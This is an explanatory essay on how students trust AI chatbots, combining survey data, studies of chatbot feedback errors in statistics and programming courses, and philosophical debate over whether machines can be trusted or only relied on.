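# Student trust in AI chatbots and how it differs from trust in conventional software

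## Students, chatbots and the question of trust

*Understanding human-AI trust in education* (Pitts and Motamedi, 2025) defines student-AI trust as a student's willingness to rely on an AI system's guidance, feedback and information when the student is uncertain and may lose something by doing so. These systems are mostly chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which answer typed questions. Students have relied on calculators and spreadsheets for decades, and researchers have an established vocabulary for trust in such tools. They still disagree about how far that vocabulary applies to a program that holds a conversation and sometimes gives wrong answers in fluent sentences.

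A first-year student might be asked to estimate the variance of parcel weights in a large shipment from a sample of five parcels weighing 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10 kilograms. Variance measures how widely values spread around their mean. The sample mean is 5, and the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1, 0 and 25, which add up to 36. The student divides 36 by five, the number of parcels, gets 7.2, and asks a chatbot whether that last step is right. The student should have divided by four, which gives 9. A sample's values lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of the whole shipment, so the squared distances come out too small on average, and the usual formula corrects for this by dividing by one less than the number of observations. A student who does not know this rule cannot tell from the chatbot's reply alone whether a "yes" or a "no" is correct.

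Philosophers often treat trust as a relation between three things. In Annette Baier's 1986 version, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, A (the trustor) trusts B (the trustee) with a valued item C. In the example, the student trusts the chatbot with the verdict on one step of arithmetic and with what depends on it, perhaps some marks and a correct idea of what a variance is. The encyclopedia's main entry on trust adds that a trustor must be open to betrayal, and must rely on the trustee to be both competent and willing to do what they are trusted to do. The idea of willingness applies less naturally to a chatbot than competence does, which is one reason to doubt that "trust" means quite the same thing here as it does between two people.

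### What students entrust to chatbots

The best recent figures come from Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, published the first wave of a survey in November 2026. Between June and September they questioned 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates, 332 students about to start there, and 1,003 students at four-year colleges across the United States, whom the polling company College Pulse found through its own panel. The researchers weighted the national answers to make them representative. They did not weight the Dartmouth answers, and women and international students are over-represented in that group, so the national sample is the better guide to how common chatbot use is. The survey asked students about their peers as well as themselves, and Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers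 Do*, reported both sets of national figures:

| Use of AI | Say they do it | Say their peers do it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarizing assigned readings | 39% | 60% |
| Outlining papers or projects | 35% | 50% |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% |
| Solving problem sets without taking time to understand the answer | 11% | 49% |
| Pasting AI text into assignments with little editing | 8% | 50% |

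The gap widens as the uses become less respectable. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think that some students hide their own cheating, but also that students may overestimate how often their peers cheat, or may report the worst thing they have seen anyone do. The figures don't show how much each of these contributes, so the true rate of pasting could be almost anywhere between 8 and 50 percent. The figure for explanations is more reliable, since students have little reason to hide that use and the two columns nearly agree. The student with the parcels is making a similar request.

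Students also see harm in these tools. According to the survey's summary page from Dartmouth (2026), 84 percent of the national sample agree that using AI for writing can hurt the development of writing skills, as do 92 percent of Dartmouth undergraduates, the highest agreement on any question. Seventy percent of the national sample think AI has made take-home work unfair. Yet 52 percent say that working back and forth with AI gives better results than they or the AI would produce alone. At Dartmouth, 70 percent of science students say AI deepens understanding, compared with 48 percent in the arts and humanities.

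How far students trust AI depends heavily on what they are trusting it with. Whitford reports that 55 percent of college students would never trust AI with personal or social decisions, and that 63 percent would never trust it with medical ones. Since 61 percent use AI to explain difficult concepts, at least 24 percent of the sample must do so while ruling it out for medical decisions. These students have no single answer to "do you trust AI?" because they trust it with a concept from a lecture but not with a decision about their health, as Baier's third place would lead us to expect.

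British figures for use are higher still. For *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom in December 2025. They found that 95 percent used AI in some way, up from 66 percent in the 2024 edition, and that 94 percent had used it to help with assessed work. Having concepts explained was again the most common use in assessed work, at 61 percent. This exactly matches the American figure, probably by chance, because the two surveys worded the question differently. A quarter had generated text and edited it before including it, and 12 percent had put AI text directly into assessed work. The change most relevant to trust is that the share of students who said false results made them less likely to use AI for their studies fell from 51 percent in 2025 to 35 percent a year later. Students may have become more trusting,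 or the chatbots may have become more accurate, and a survey of attitudes cannot separate the two.

Besides explanations, students often want feedback on existing work. In the University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, 63 percent of undergraduates reported using AI when they write and edit. Four in five of those used it to proofread at the end, and 28 percent used it to produce a first draft. Michigan students also used AI for help with programming and planning their work. Pitts and Motamedi describe chatbots that review code much as a classmate might, pointing out misleading variable names and suggesting improvements. The Dartmouth respondents mention study guides and practice quizzes. Schoolchildren seem more interested in getting answers directly. In a survey of teenagers reported by Education Week (2026), the most common use was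 finding answers to homework problems, at 61 percent, compared with 51 percent for explanations of challenging concepts. Teenagers also used AI to check their own answers.

These requests require different kinds of trust. A student can read a proofread paragraph and reject a bad change on sight. A worked solution or an assessment of someone's reasoning is harder to judge if the student doesn't already know how to do the problem.

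### What a chatbot is

A large language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The input is text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. To train the model, engineers run passages from an enormous body of text through it, compare its probabilities with the token that actually followed, and adjust the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the model continues a passage about variance much as textbooks, lecture notes and forum posts do, including a good deal of correct statistics. Unless someone connects it to a search tool, though, it generates this text without looking anything up, and the rule about dividing by four exists in the model only as a pattern spread across its parameters.

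Developers train the model further to answer questions rather than just continue text, using examples of good replies, people's judgments about which of two replies is better, and problems whose solutions a program can check. They then wrap it in conventional software, which combines the student's question, the conversation so far and a set of standing instructions, called the system prompt, into one text and passes it to the model. The model produces the reply by continuing this text token by token, with some element of chance. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) describes a simple example, the teaching platform StudyLabs, which was tried out at the University of Munich. StudyLabs sent the task, the lecturer's solution, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer to OpenAI's model GPT-4, with a system prompt that called for consistently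 positive, motivating language. Many chatbots now also search the web, run code, or work through a problem at length before they reply.

A good human tutor may sound hesitant when unsure, and a student can notice this. When the operator has asked for encouragement in every reply, a student can tell very little from an encouraging tone about whether the statistics in the reply are right.

### The learner as the one who trusts

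An accountant who doubts a spreadsheet total can add up the column. The student who got 7.2 has no easy way to check the chatbot's reply, because checking it requires the knowledge the student was asking for. This makes learners a special case among AI users, since they are often the least able to check the answers they get.

A chatbot can fail this student in two ways, which *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers configure for their classes, calls "missed errors" and "false errors". In a missed error, the chatbot overlooks a mistake or affirms a wrong answer, as it would by approving the division by five. In a false error, it marks a correct answer wrong, as it would by telling a student who had divided by four to think again. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), drawing on earlier research, notes that students find missed errors harder to detect. This makes sense because a false error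 contradicts what the student believed, which gives them a reason to look again, whereas a missed error agrees with them.

In the Munich trial, seventy students sat a mock exam of 38 exercises in January 2024, and Herklotz and colleagues read all 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 produced. They found at least one error in 167 of them, or 7 percent, even though the model had the lecturer's solutions. Of these 167 pieces, 137 were on answers the student had got wrong. The figures in their table work out to errors in about 11 percent of the feedback on wrong answers and less than 3 percent of the feedback on right ones. The students who most needed correction were therefore about four times as likely to get faulty feedback. That version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the 7 percent error rate is a poor guide to the chatbots students use today. It would be more interesting to know whether newer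 models still make more errors in feedback on wrong answers, which an overall accuracy score would not show.

Some of the Munich errors were easy to spot. Several students correctly wrote that each extra euro of household income was associated with 0.3021 euros more vacation spending, but received feedback that the real figure was 30 cents. Herklotz and colleagues point out that even this error could unsettle a student who was already unsure. Other feedback confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories have none. Such an explanation reads as smoothly as a correct one, and a first-term student has nothing to check it against.

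Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested how well learners notice a chatbot's errors. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics, planted factual errors in its answers, and had 177 college students and adult learners use it while working on practice problems. Participants could consult an online textbook and search engines, and a button under every reply let them report problems for a small cash bonus. According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had about a 15 percent chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, against 60 to 66 percent for those who encountered none. The reporting figure may understate what people noticed, because a learner can doubt an answer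 without pressing the button, but the drop in scores is stronger evidence that the errors misled learners.

The way participants checked replies explains much of this. Some compared the reply with what they already knew, and looked no further if the two did not conflict. This is a quick and sensible check for an expert, but it is useless to the student with the parcels, because an approving reply agrees with the student's mistake. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially on a topic new to them. Scores dropped more among learners with less prior knowledge of statistics when they met errors, and learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors correctly more often. In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) cite overtrust, cognitive overload and a preference for short-term gains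 as reasons why learners miss errors.

Students have always had to take some things from teachers on trust, and teachers make mistakes too. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) argues that in computer science courses, a teaching assistant can recheck a doubtful statement unprompted or take it to the course instructor, while the chatbots in the study could do neither. Chatbots that run code and search for sources have since narrowed that difference, but students still cannot be sure that any particular reply has been checked in these ways.

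Tiffany Li, who led the planted-error study, suggests that instructors might keep students from using chatbots when they first learn a concept, and allow chatbots later, when the class knows the basics and is revising for a test. The advice is reasonable given her evidence, but it conflicts with how students use chatbots. In both the American and the British surveys, the academic use that students report most often is having a concept explained.

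## What the definition of student-AI trust requires

Pitts and Motamedi based their definition of student-AI trust on older definitions. It describes a "willingness to rely" on guidance, feedback and information "under conditions of uncertainty and potential vulnerability", and each of those phrases affects which students count as trusting a chatbot. For example, whether a student who copies a chatbot's answer late at night because nobody else is available counts depends on how one reads "willingness".

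### Willingness or attitude

The idea of willingness comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust between two people at work as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor expects the other party to do something that matters to the trustor, and this willingness holds whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. Mayer and colleagues distinguished this willingness from acting on it. A supervisor may trust an employee for years, but she takes no risk until she hands over an important account. Mayer and colleagues proposed that she will hand it over only when her trust exceeds the risk she sees.

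The definition needs willingness to distinguish trust from use. A student who would gladly ask a chatbot about variance still trusts it while sitting in an exam hall without a phone. If a lecturer makes everyone submit drafts to a chatbot, a student may use it without trusting it.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on autopilots and similar systems. They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. They called the 1995 definition the most widely used but rejected its central word. They drew on Ajzen and Fishbein's psychological model, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See treated trust as an attitude in this model because workload and people's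 confidence in their own skill can also affect what they do. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

The disagreement over whether trust is a willingness or an attitude matters for students too. Suppose two classmates both think a chatbot gets most statistics questions right and some wrong. One has an assignment due in an hour and is willing to take its word, while the other has a free afternoon and would rather use the textbook. The first student trusts the chatbot more if trust is willingness, but if trust is an attitude, they trust it equally and the deadline explains why only one is willing to rely on it. In that case, a teacher who wanted the first student to rely on it less would do better to extend the deadline than to warn the class about chatbot errors.

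The two definitions are closer than their wording suggests. Mayer and colleagues at one point call the willingness in their definition an attitude, and both papers distinguish trust from acting on it. Pitts and Motamedi follow Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition in calling trust a willingness. Their phrase "willingness to rely" also appears in Moorman and colleagues' 1993 definition of trust in exchange partners, which Lee and See quote as an example of the approach they reject. Pitts and Motamedi's clause about uncertainty and vulnerability is closer to Lee and See's wording.

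Pitts and Motamedi's definition doesn't mention expectation, which is part of both older definitions. Mayer and colleagues base willingness on an expectation that the other party will perform, and Lee and See's attitude is itself an expectation of help. Pitts and Motamedi probably take this for granted, since they say just beforehand that the definitions they reviewed share an expectation that the trustee will act in line with the trustor's interests. As worded, though, their definition covers willingness for any reason, including having nobody else to ask.

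The definition of student-AI trust also drops Mayer and colleagues' restriction to parties whom the trustor sees as acting by choice. In their example, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. A definition for chatbots can hardly keep that restriction, although some philosophers would say that people can only rely on machines, never trust them, because machines don't act by choice.

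### Guidance, feedback and information

Information, feedback and guidance are different things a student might take from a chatbot. The rule for calculating a sample variance is information, a verdict on the student's own calculation is feedback, and advice to revise a certain chapter or try a certain method is guidance. Without these three nouns, the definition would describe trust in AI generally, and researchers could learn little from it about a student who accepts explanations of concepts but would never take medical advice from the same program. Mayer and colleagues made the same point about trust in people. They argued that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?", noting that a person can be highly able in one technical area and have little aptitude for dealing with customers.

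The definition also leaves out trusting a chatbot with personal information. Pitts and Motamedi say that trust can influence whether students give personal information to an AI system, but giving information is different from relying on information received. A student might accept everything a chatbot says about statistics but refuse to tell it their name because they distrust the company that stores the conversation. The definition treats privacy only as something a student may lose while seeking help.

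### Uncertainty and what a student can lose

The uncertainty clause excludes cases where the student can easily see whether the output is right. A student who asks a chatbot to put six book titles in alphabetical order, for example, can check the list at a glance, so accepting it takes no trust. The vulnerability clause excludes idle questions, where the student would lose nothing from a wrong answer. As Mayer and colleagues put it, being vulnerable means having something important to lose.

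Pitts and Motamedi connect vulnerability with the accuracy and reliability of the system, and with risks to privacy, learning outcomes and intellectual growth. Accuracy is strictly a property of the chatbot, so what the student loses through inaccuracy is a correct idea of the subject, and perhaps marks. Pitts and Motamedi (2026), in *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, repeat the definition and review research in which students also worry about plagiarism, unfair advantage and becoming dependent on AI. These losses come about in different ways, and several of them don't require the chatbot to make a mistake:

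| What the student can lose | How it can happen | Must the chatbot be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A correct idea of the subject | The student believes a false explanation | Yes |
| Marks | The student hands in a wrong answer, or a right one by a method the examiner will not credit | Usually |
| Time | The student follows a suggestion that leads nowhere | Usually |
| Standing | A teacher regards the student's use of AI as cheating | No |
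| Privacy | The student types in personal details | No |
| Learning | The student reads a solution instead of working one out | No |

Lost learning is the hardest entry to fit into the older definitions, in which the trustor is vulnerable because the other party may fail to do what the trustor expects. A student who asks for a correct solution, gets one and learns nothing from it has not been let down in that sense, because the chatbot did what the student wanted.

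The computer science paper *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust relative to a "contract", the function a user expects the system to fulfil. A person trusts an AI model with a contract if they perceive it as trustworthy to that contract and accept vulnerability to its actions. If a student expects only a correct solution, the chatbot fulfils the contract by providing one, even though the student loses practice, perhaps without realising it. The same solution can break the contract if the student expects help with learning.

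The 2025 wording requires only some vulnerability and doesn't say it must come from a failure of the system. Lost learning therefore fits the definition, and Pitts and Motamedi evidently meant it to, since they name learning outcomes among the risks. Treating lost learning as part of trust makes more sense when the student wants to learn. For a student who only wants to finish the homework, it is a side effect of relying on the chatbot, much as weaker mental arithmetic might be of relying on a calculator.

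A student who does want to learn may also find it hard to tell at the time whether they are learning. Feng, Tian and Zhao (2026), in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators*, interviewed four junior-high students and a science teacher in China before building a mathematics tutor. The students and the teacher both described students following a worked example but being unable to solve a variation of it later, which the researchers call "fake understanding". The teacher checked for this by changing the conditions of the problem and seeing whether the student could still solve it. Five interviews can't establish how common this is, but they do show that a student who has confirmed that an answer is right may still not know whether they could solve the next problem alone.

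### Trustworthiness, distrust and confidence

A student's trust in a chatbot is distinct from the chatbot's trustworthiness. Pitts and Motamedi take this distinction from *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), which describes a model in which users cannot observe a system's actual trustworthiness and have to infer it from cues. For a student, the cues might be fluent prose, a lecturer's recommendation or a run of earlier answers that proved correct. Those correct answers are much more closely connected with how well the chatbot works than fluent prose is. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when trustworthiness causes it, and suggest testing this by asking whether the user's trust would change if someone changed how well the system could fulfil its contract. A student who relies on a chatbot's encouraging tone would fail this test if the tone stayed the same while its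 answers got worse.

Pitts and Motamedi treat distrust as an active negative expectation that can exist alongside trust, so low trust and high distrust are different conditions. Someone opening a chatbot for the first time may have little trust and little distrust. A student who has caught it inventing references may distrust it, expecting it to do so again. *Trust in automation* uses "distrust" to mean trust that falls short of what the system can do, so readers of both literatures can easily confuse the two senses.

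Some evidence suggests that trust and distrust are separate. Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, argue from theory and questionnaire research that studies of explainable AI should consider both. In education, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 178 instructors at one American university in March 2024 for *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* and found that high trust did not necessarily go with low distrust. This result is less surprising given that the trust items concern benefits, such as making instructors more efficient, while the distrust items concern harms, such as students losing skills through heavy use. An instructor can consistently believe in both.

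Under the definitions of Jacovi and colleagues, someone cannot both trust and distrust a chatbot over the same task, since trust means accepting vulnerability for a given contract and distrust means refusing it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate user trust, describes an ideal user who can trust a machine for certain tasks and appropriately distrust it for others. This distinction between tasks is enough to describe most of what students say about chatbots, without a special theory of distrust.

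Confidence also differs from trust, a distinction Mayer and colleagues borrow from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Most people show confidence when they leave the house every morning without a weapon and never consider the alternative. Trust means choosing one course over another while knowing that others may disappoint you. A first-year student who has never heard that chatbots make mistakes, asks one whether to divide by five, and accepts its "yes" has confidence in the chatbot. The student is unaware that the situation is uncertain and that marks are at risk.

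It is unclear whether this student also has student-AI trust. The student does face uncertainty and vulnerability, which may be all the 2025 wording requires. On the older view, the student would have to recognise the risk to be willing to take it. Pitts and Motamedi don't settle the matter, because later in the same paper they define human-AI trust in general as confidence in a system's capacity to act intelligently, reliably and in line with the user's goals. Their 2026 paper likewise describes trust as how confident students feel in AI outputs. Still, a warning that chatbots make mistakes would be new to the confident student, while a student who trusts in Luhmann's sense has already taken that possibility into account.

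Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is entirely predictable, so employees don't want to bring him any. Praise from a chatbot instructed to encourage everyone is just as predictable, but that doesn't give students a reason to trust it.

### Applying the definition to students

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its written specification. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025) gave 14 master's students at the University of Porto two Dafny problems. The students had half an hour for each and could use ChatGPT on one of them. They averaged 17.39 points out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.36 without it. Seven students said they trusted ChatGPT's responses, and the other seven said they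 did not.

Two of the students who trusted ChatGPT said they did so because of the verifier. One explained that Dafny makes it easy to find out whether a suggestion is correct. When that is true, the student is trusting the verifier. The definition does not count this as trust in ChatGPT, because the check removes the uncertainty before the student depends on the code. Mayer and colleagues would reach much the same conclusion, since they treat monitoring as a way to avoid risk, and the willingness they require has to hold whether or not monitoring is possible. This student's stated reason suggests that they might not be willing to rely on ChatGPT without the verifier.

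The verifier cannot check everything, however. Students received the specification for one part of each problem and had to write it themselves for another, working from a description in ordinary language. One description was of a method that adds a value to the end of a queue. If the specification required only that the queue grow by one item, the verifier would accept a program that added the wrong item. A student who took such a specification from ChatGPT without studying it would be relying on it under real uncertainty, which does count as trust.

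Another student who reported trust said that they did not feel comfortable in Dafny and so "I have to trust". Read literally, the definition includes this student, because they were willing to rely on ChatGPT, could not be sure of it, and could have ended up with a wrong solution. Under the older definitions, it is doubtful whether this was trust. Mayer and colleagues list a lack of alternatives among the reasons why people cooperate without trust, and for Lee and See the answer depends on whether the student expected ChatGPT to help. The student also acted with less resignation than the remark suggests. When ChatGPT got stuck on one variable, the student asked it which other variable could replace that one, and then made the change by hand.

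*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of reliance without positive expectations. In interviews with eight graduate students in computer science, one student called AI "terrible at math" and also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Pal and colleagues can describe this as low trust with high reliance because they define trust as willingness based on positive expectations. The 2025 wording leaves out those expectations, so under it the same student trusts AI simply by being willing to rely on it. This seems wrong, and adding positive expectations to the definition would correct it.

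The Porto students may also have had little to lose beyond half an hour and perhaps some pride. They took part voluntarily and anonymously, and knew that the exercise could not affect their grades. Scharowski and Perrig write that trust in AI is hard to measure with simplified tasks that may create no real uncertainty. A lack of real stakes causes a similar problem. When students in such a study say that they trust ChatGPT, they may be reporting a favourable opinion on which they have had to risk little.

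In the mathematics study, the decisive issue was whether the tutor used methods the students had been taught. Feng and colleagues gave their tutor for 12 days to 12 junior-high students preparing for the Zhongkao, China's senior-high entrance exam. One eighth-grader noticed that a solution used high-school knowledge. "After I saw that I had not learned it, I stopped reading," she said. In earlier trials, one student lost confidence in the tutor when it used the cotangent, and another rejected a solution with vectors until the tutor switched to junior-high methods.

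The definition does not count the eighth-grader's decision as trust, because she was unwilling to rely on that guidance. Her decision does not show that she distrusted the tutor's mathematics, since she may have believed the answer but been unable to follow the method. Feng and colleagues conclude that students judged the tutor's trustworthiness by its fit with the curriculum. Students have a practical reason to do this because, according to the researchers, a valid method from outside the syllabus may not earn marks for working. In the contract language, the eighth-grader may have trusted the tutor to be right, but not to solve the problem in a way she could understand and use in the exam. Asking her whether its answers were accurate would not have revealed this distinction.

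In a last example, a student pastes each question from an ungraded worksheet into a chatbot and copies out the replies without caring whether they are right. Lee and See would say that this does not involve trust, since none of the student's goals depends on a correct answer. Under the 2025 definition, the answer depends on who decides what counts as a loss. An observer could call the student vulnerable because they may well miss some learning, but it would be odd to call someone trusting for risking something they do not value. On the more sensible reading, this student does not trust the chatbot to be correct, though they may still trust it with something smaller, such as producing answers that look good enough to a teacher glancing over the page. In the Dartmouth survey, some students admitted solving problem sets with AI without stopping to understand the answers. Some of them presumably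 believed the answers were right and others did not care, but the work they handed in would look the same.

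## How trust differs from reliance

Reliance on a chatbot means acting on its output, whatever the user's attitude. Many philosophers argue that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust one, because a machine is the wrong kind of thing to trust. They would say that even a student who believes a chatbot's output is relying on it, not trusting it. They use "reliance" to mean depending on something without expecting goodwill or commitment from it, so for them the word describes an attitude as well as an act.

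### The argument against trusting chatbots

The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to Baier's 1986 paper. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates it with a lecturer who comes to use a person walking past the door at five to twelve every day as the signal to leave for class. If the passer-by doesn't appear one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no reasonable complaint. The lecturer would feel betrayed, however, if the passer-by had promised to knock and then failed to. Baier took the possibility of betrayal as a sign of trust, and held that people can rely on objects but not trust them.

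Later philosophers disagreed about what we expect of people we trust. Baier thought we expect goodwill. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Katherine Hawley proposed in 2014 that to trust someone is to believe they have made a commitment and to rely on them to fulfil it. Ordinary machines cannot be trusted on either Baier's or Hawley's account. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones making the same point in 1996: "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted".

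The application to chatbots is short. Trust can be betrayed, and only someone capable of goodwill or commitment can betray it. A chatbot is capable of neither, so a student can rely on it but cannot properly trust it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reached this conclusion about AI by dividing trust into five parts:

| Part of A's trust in B | Can AI fill B's place, according to Ryan? |
|---|---|
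| A has confidence that B will do something | Yes |
| A believes that B is competent to do it | Yes |
| A is vulnerable to B's actions | Yes |
| B can betray A | No |
| A thinks B acts from goodwill or from a commitment to their relationship | No |

On some accounts, trust is a prediction about what someone will do and requires only confidence, competence and vulnerability. Ryan argues that these accounts describe reliance rather than trust. He was responding to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to trust AI, and he worried, among other things, that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it. A student who says that a chatbot broke their trust may overlook the people who chose the model and wrote its instructions.

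Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks. A chatbot that explains variance, edits essays and writes programs does not fit that description well. His argument still largely applies, because it rests on the claims that AI has no emotions and cannot be responsible for its actions, and being able to do more tasks does not change either.

Students may trust chatbots even if Ryan is right that trust in AI is misplaced, since people often misplace trust, for instance in swindlers. A student may believe that a chatbot cares whether they pass, and researchers can study that belief whether or not it is true. According to *Psychological Factors Influencing University Students' Trust in AI-Based Learning Assistants* (2025), users of assistants with humanlike language, names or avatars may feel "disappointed or even betrayed" when the replies are generic or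 insensitive. Such feelings would suggest that these users had trusted the assistant in Baier's sense, though they would not show that the trust was reasonable.

### Trust that needs no goodwill

Nguyen argues that people can trust things that are not agents. Climbers talk of trusting a rope, and earthquake survivors say they no longer trust the ground. Nguyen describes this kind of trust as an unquestioning attitude, which means relying on something while putting its reliability out of mind. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests it before each step, whereas on a pavement the same person walks while thinking about something else. This disposition comes in degrees, so a person can check occasionally and still trust.

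Nguyen also has an explanation for why people feel betrayed by objects. When people stop questioning an object, they make it part of how they think and act, almost as if it were part of them. Its failure then feels like a failure of their own memory or hands, which is worse than disappointment even though nobody has wronged them.

Suppose two students ask a chatbot how to calculate a sample variance. One writes down the reply and moves on, while the other checks the formula in a textbook before using it. Both rely on the reply to some extent, but only the first trusts it in Nguyen's sense, by accepting it without question. Nguyen's sense of trust describes the risk to learners well, since the student who doesn't question the reply is the one who will miss a mistake. It differs from the trust that Mayer and colleagues describe, because someone who has stopped thinking about whether the chatbot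 is reliable is not thinking about the risk at all.

This only partly answers Ryan, though. Nguyen accepts that trust in people is a different form of trust, and does not claim that objects deserve moral criticism. Ryan could agree with this and still say that a chatbot cannot be trusted in the way a teacher can.

Coliva (2025, *Hinge trust*) goes further and rejects the idea that trust is reliance plus something extra, such as goodwill. Drawing on Wittgenstein, Coliva describes trust as a basic stance towards people, objects, the environment and one's own senses that comes before anyone can form justified beliefs. If this is right, Ryan's list of parts is the wrong way to analyse trust at its most basic. Coliva's account probably fits trust in the ground or one's eyesight better than trust in a chatbot, because most students could reason about what to believe long before they first used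 one.

*Beyond the algorithm* describes another approach, Simion and Kelp's view that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations. Goodwill is welcome but unnecessary. On this view, an AI system's obligations come from its functions, including those its designers intended and those that arise from a history of successful performance. *Beyond the algorithm* presents this as a way to distinguish trustworthiness from mere reliability. The two kinds of function could conflict in a chatbot. For example, a company may design a tutor to help students learn, but the tutor's record of success may consist mostly of finishing their homework.

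### Contracts

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* borrows the idea of commitment from Hawley but requires only that a model be capable of maintaining its contract. The model does not have to care about the user or promise anything. Jacovi and colleagues insist that anyone discussing trust in AI should state the contract, and they show why with a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly only half the time. If an explanation of the model reveals that it does better on some types of case than on others, the user can tell when to depend on it, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means trusting that one can distinguish the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. A student might similarly depend on a chatbot for definitions but not for choosing a statistical test.

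Ryan could reply that expecting a machine to do what it is capable of is still just reliance. Jacovi and colleagues accept Baier's distinction, including her view that people rely on a stool to hold their weight without trusting it. They think AI is different because people attribute intentions to it, and they define AI as automation to which the user attributes intent. Whether a student trusts a chatbot or only relies on it therefore depends on how the student thinks of it. A student who regards it as a text predictor only relies on it, while a classmate who thinks it is trying to help trusts it, even if they ask the same question and get the same reply.

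Jacovi and colleagues agree with Ryan that AI has no real intentions, but they disagree about how to assess an attitude based partly on the mistaken belief that it does. Ryan would call the attitude misplaced in every case, whereas Jacovi and colleagues consider it warranted if the system's capability causes it. Their approach is more useful to a teacher, who needs to distinguish a student with good evidence about a chatbot from one who was impressed by its tone. Ryan could make the same distinction between well-founded and ill-founded reliance, so the choice between the words "trust" and "reliance" matters little here.

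### Trust in the makers

Perhaps students who say they trust a chatbot really trust the people behind it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting AI tools in general as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use them. Sanford Goldberg, whose work Nguyen discusses, similarly thinks people hold designers to account when a product fails. On this view, anger at a broken phone is really anger at the company that made it.

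Nguyen objects first that engineers do not fully understand or control some of the systems they build with machine learning, so trust in such a system cannot simply be trust in what they intended. The second objection is that trust in a particular object can be separate from trust in its manufacturer. A climber wants to know whether a rope is still safe after years of use, and the manufacturer's good intentions cannot settle that. Likewise, a student could think highly of OpenAI and still doubt a particular answer about variance.

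It may also be unclear whom the student is trusting. A student who received wrong feedback in the Munich trial could not easily have known whether to blame OpenAI, the lecturer or the StudyLabs platform. Jacovi and colleagues use the term "interpersonal trust by proxy" for trust that rests on the developer, and they leave it out of their definition. Trust in the developer is a reason to rely on a chatbot, but it explains a student's choice of product better than why they accept one answer and doubt the next.

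### Whether a chatbot can have goodwill

The claim that machines have neither goodwill nor commitments is less secure for chatbots than it was for earlier machines. Jones's sentence allows for artificial agents, though her examples of things with wills in a generous sense were firms and government bodies. Developers now publish the values they train their models to have. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution that explains how its Claude models should act and why, and it uses this document in training.

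On Hawley's account, the clearest commitment here is Anthropic's, since the company wrote and published the document. That supports the view that students trust the makers. On Baier's account, the issue is whether a model trained to act for a user's benefit has goodwill. If goodwill is a stable disposition to act for someone else's good, a successfully trained model could have it, and researchers would have to test its behaviour to find out. If goodwill requires feeling, as Ryan assumes, good behaviour alone can't establish it.

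Jones's later work adds the more specific condition that a trustworthy person treats being counted on to do something as a reason to do it. If a student tells a chatbot that they will hand in its answer without checking it, the chatbot might go over its work again. This would show that the chatbot responds to being relied on, but philosophers would still disagree about whether it does so for a reason in Jones's sense.

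### What the 2025 definition describes

Ryan's argument does not apply to Pitts and Motamedi's definition of student-AI trust, because he argues against a stronger idea of trust. Their definition does not include goodwill, commitment or betrayal, so in Ryan's terms it describes reliance under risk.

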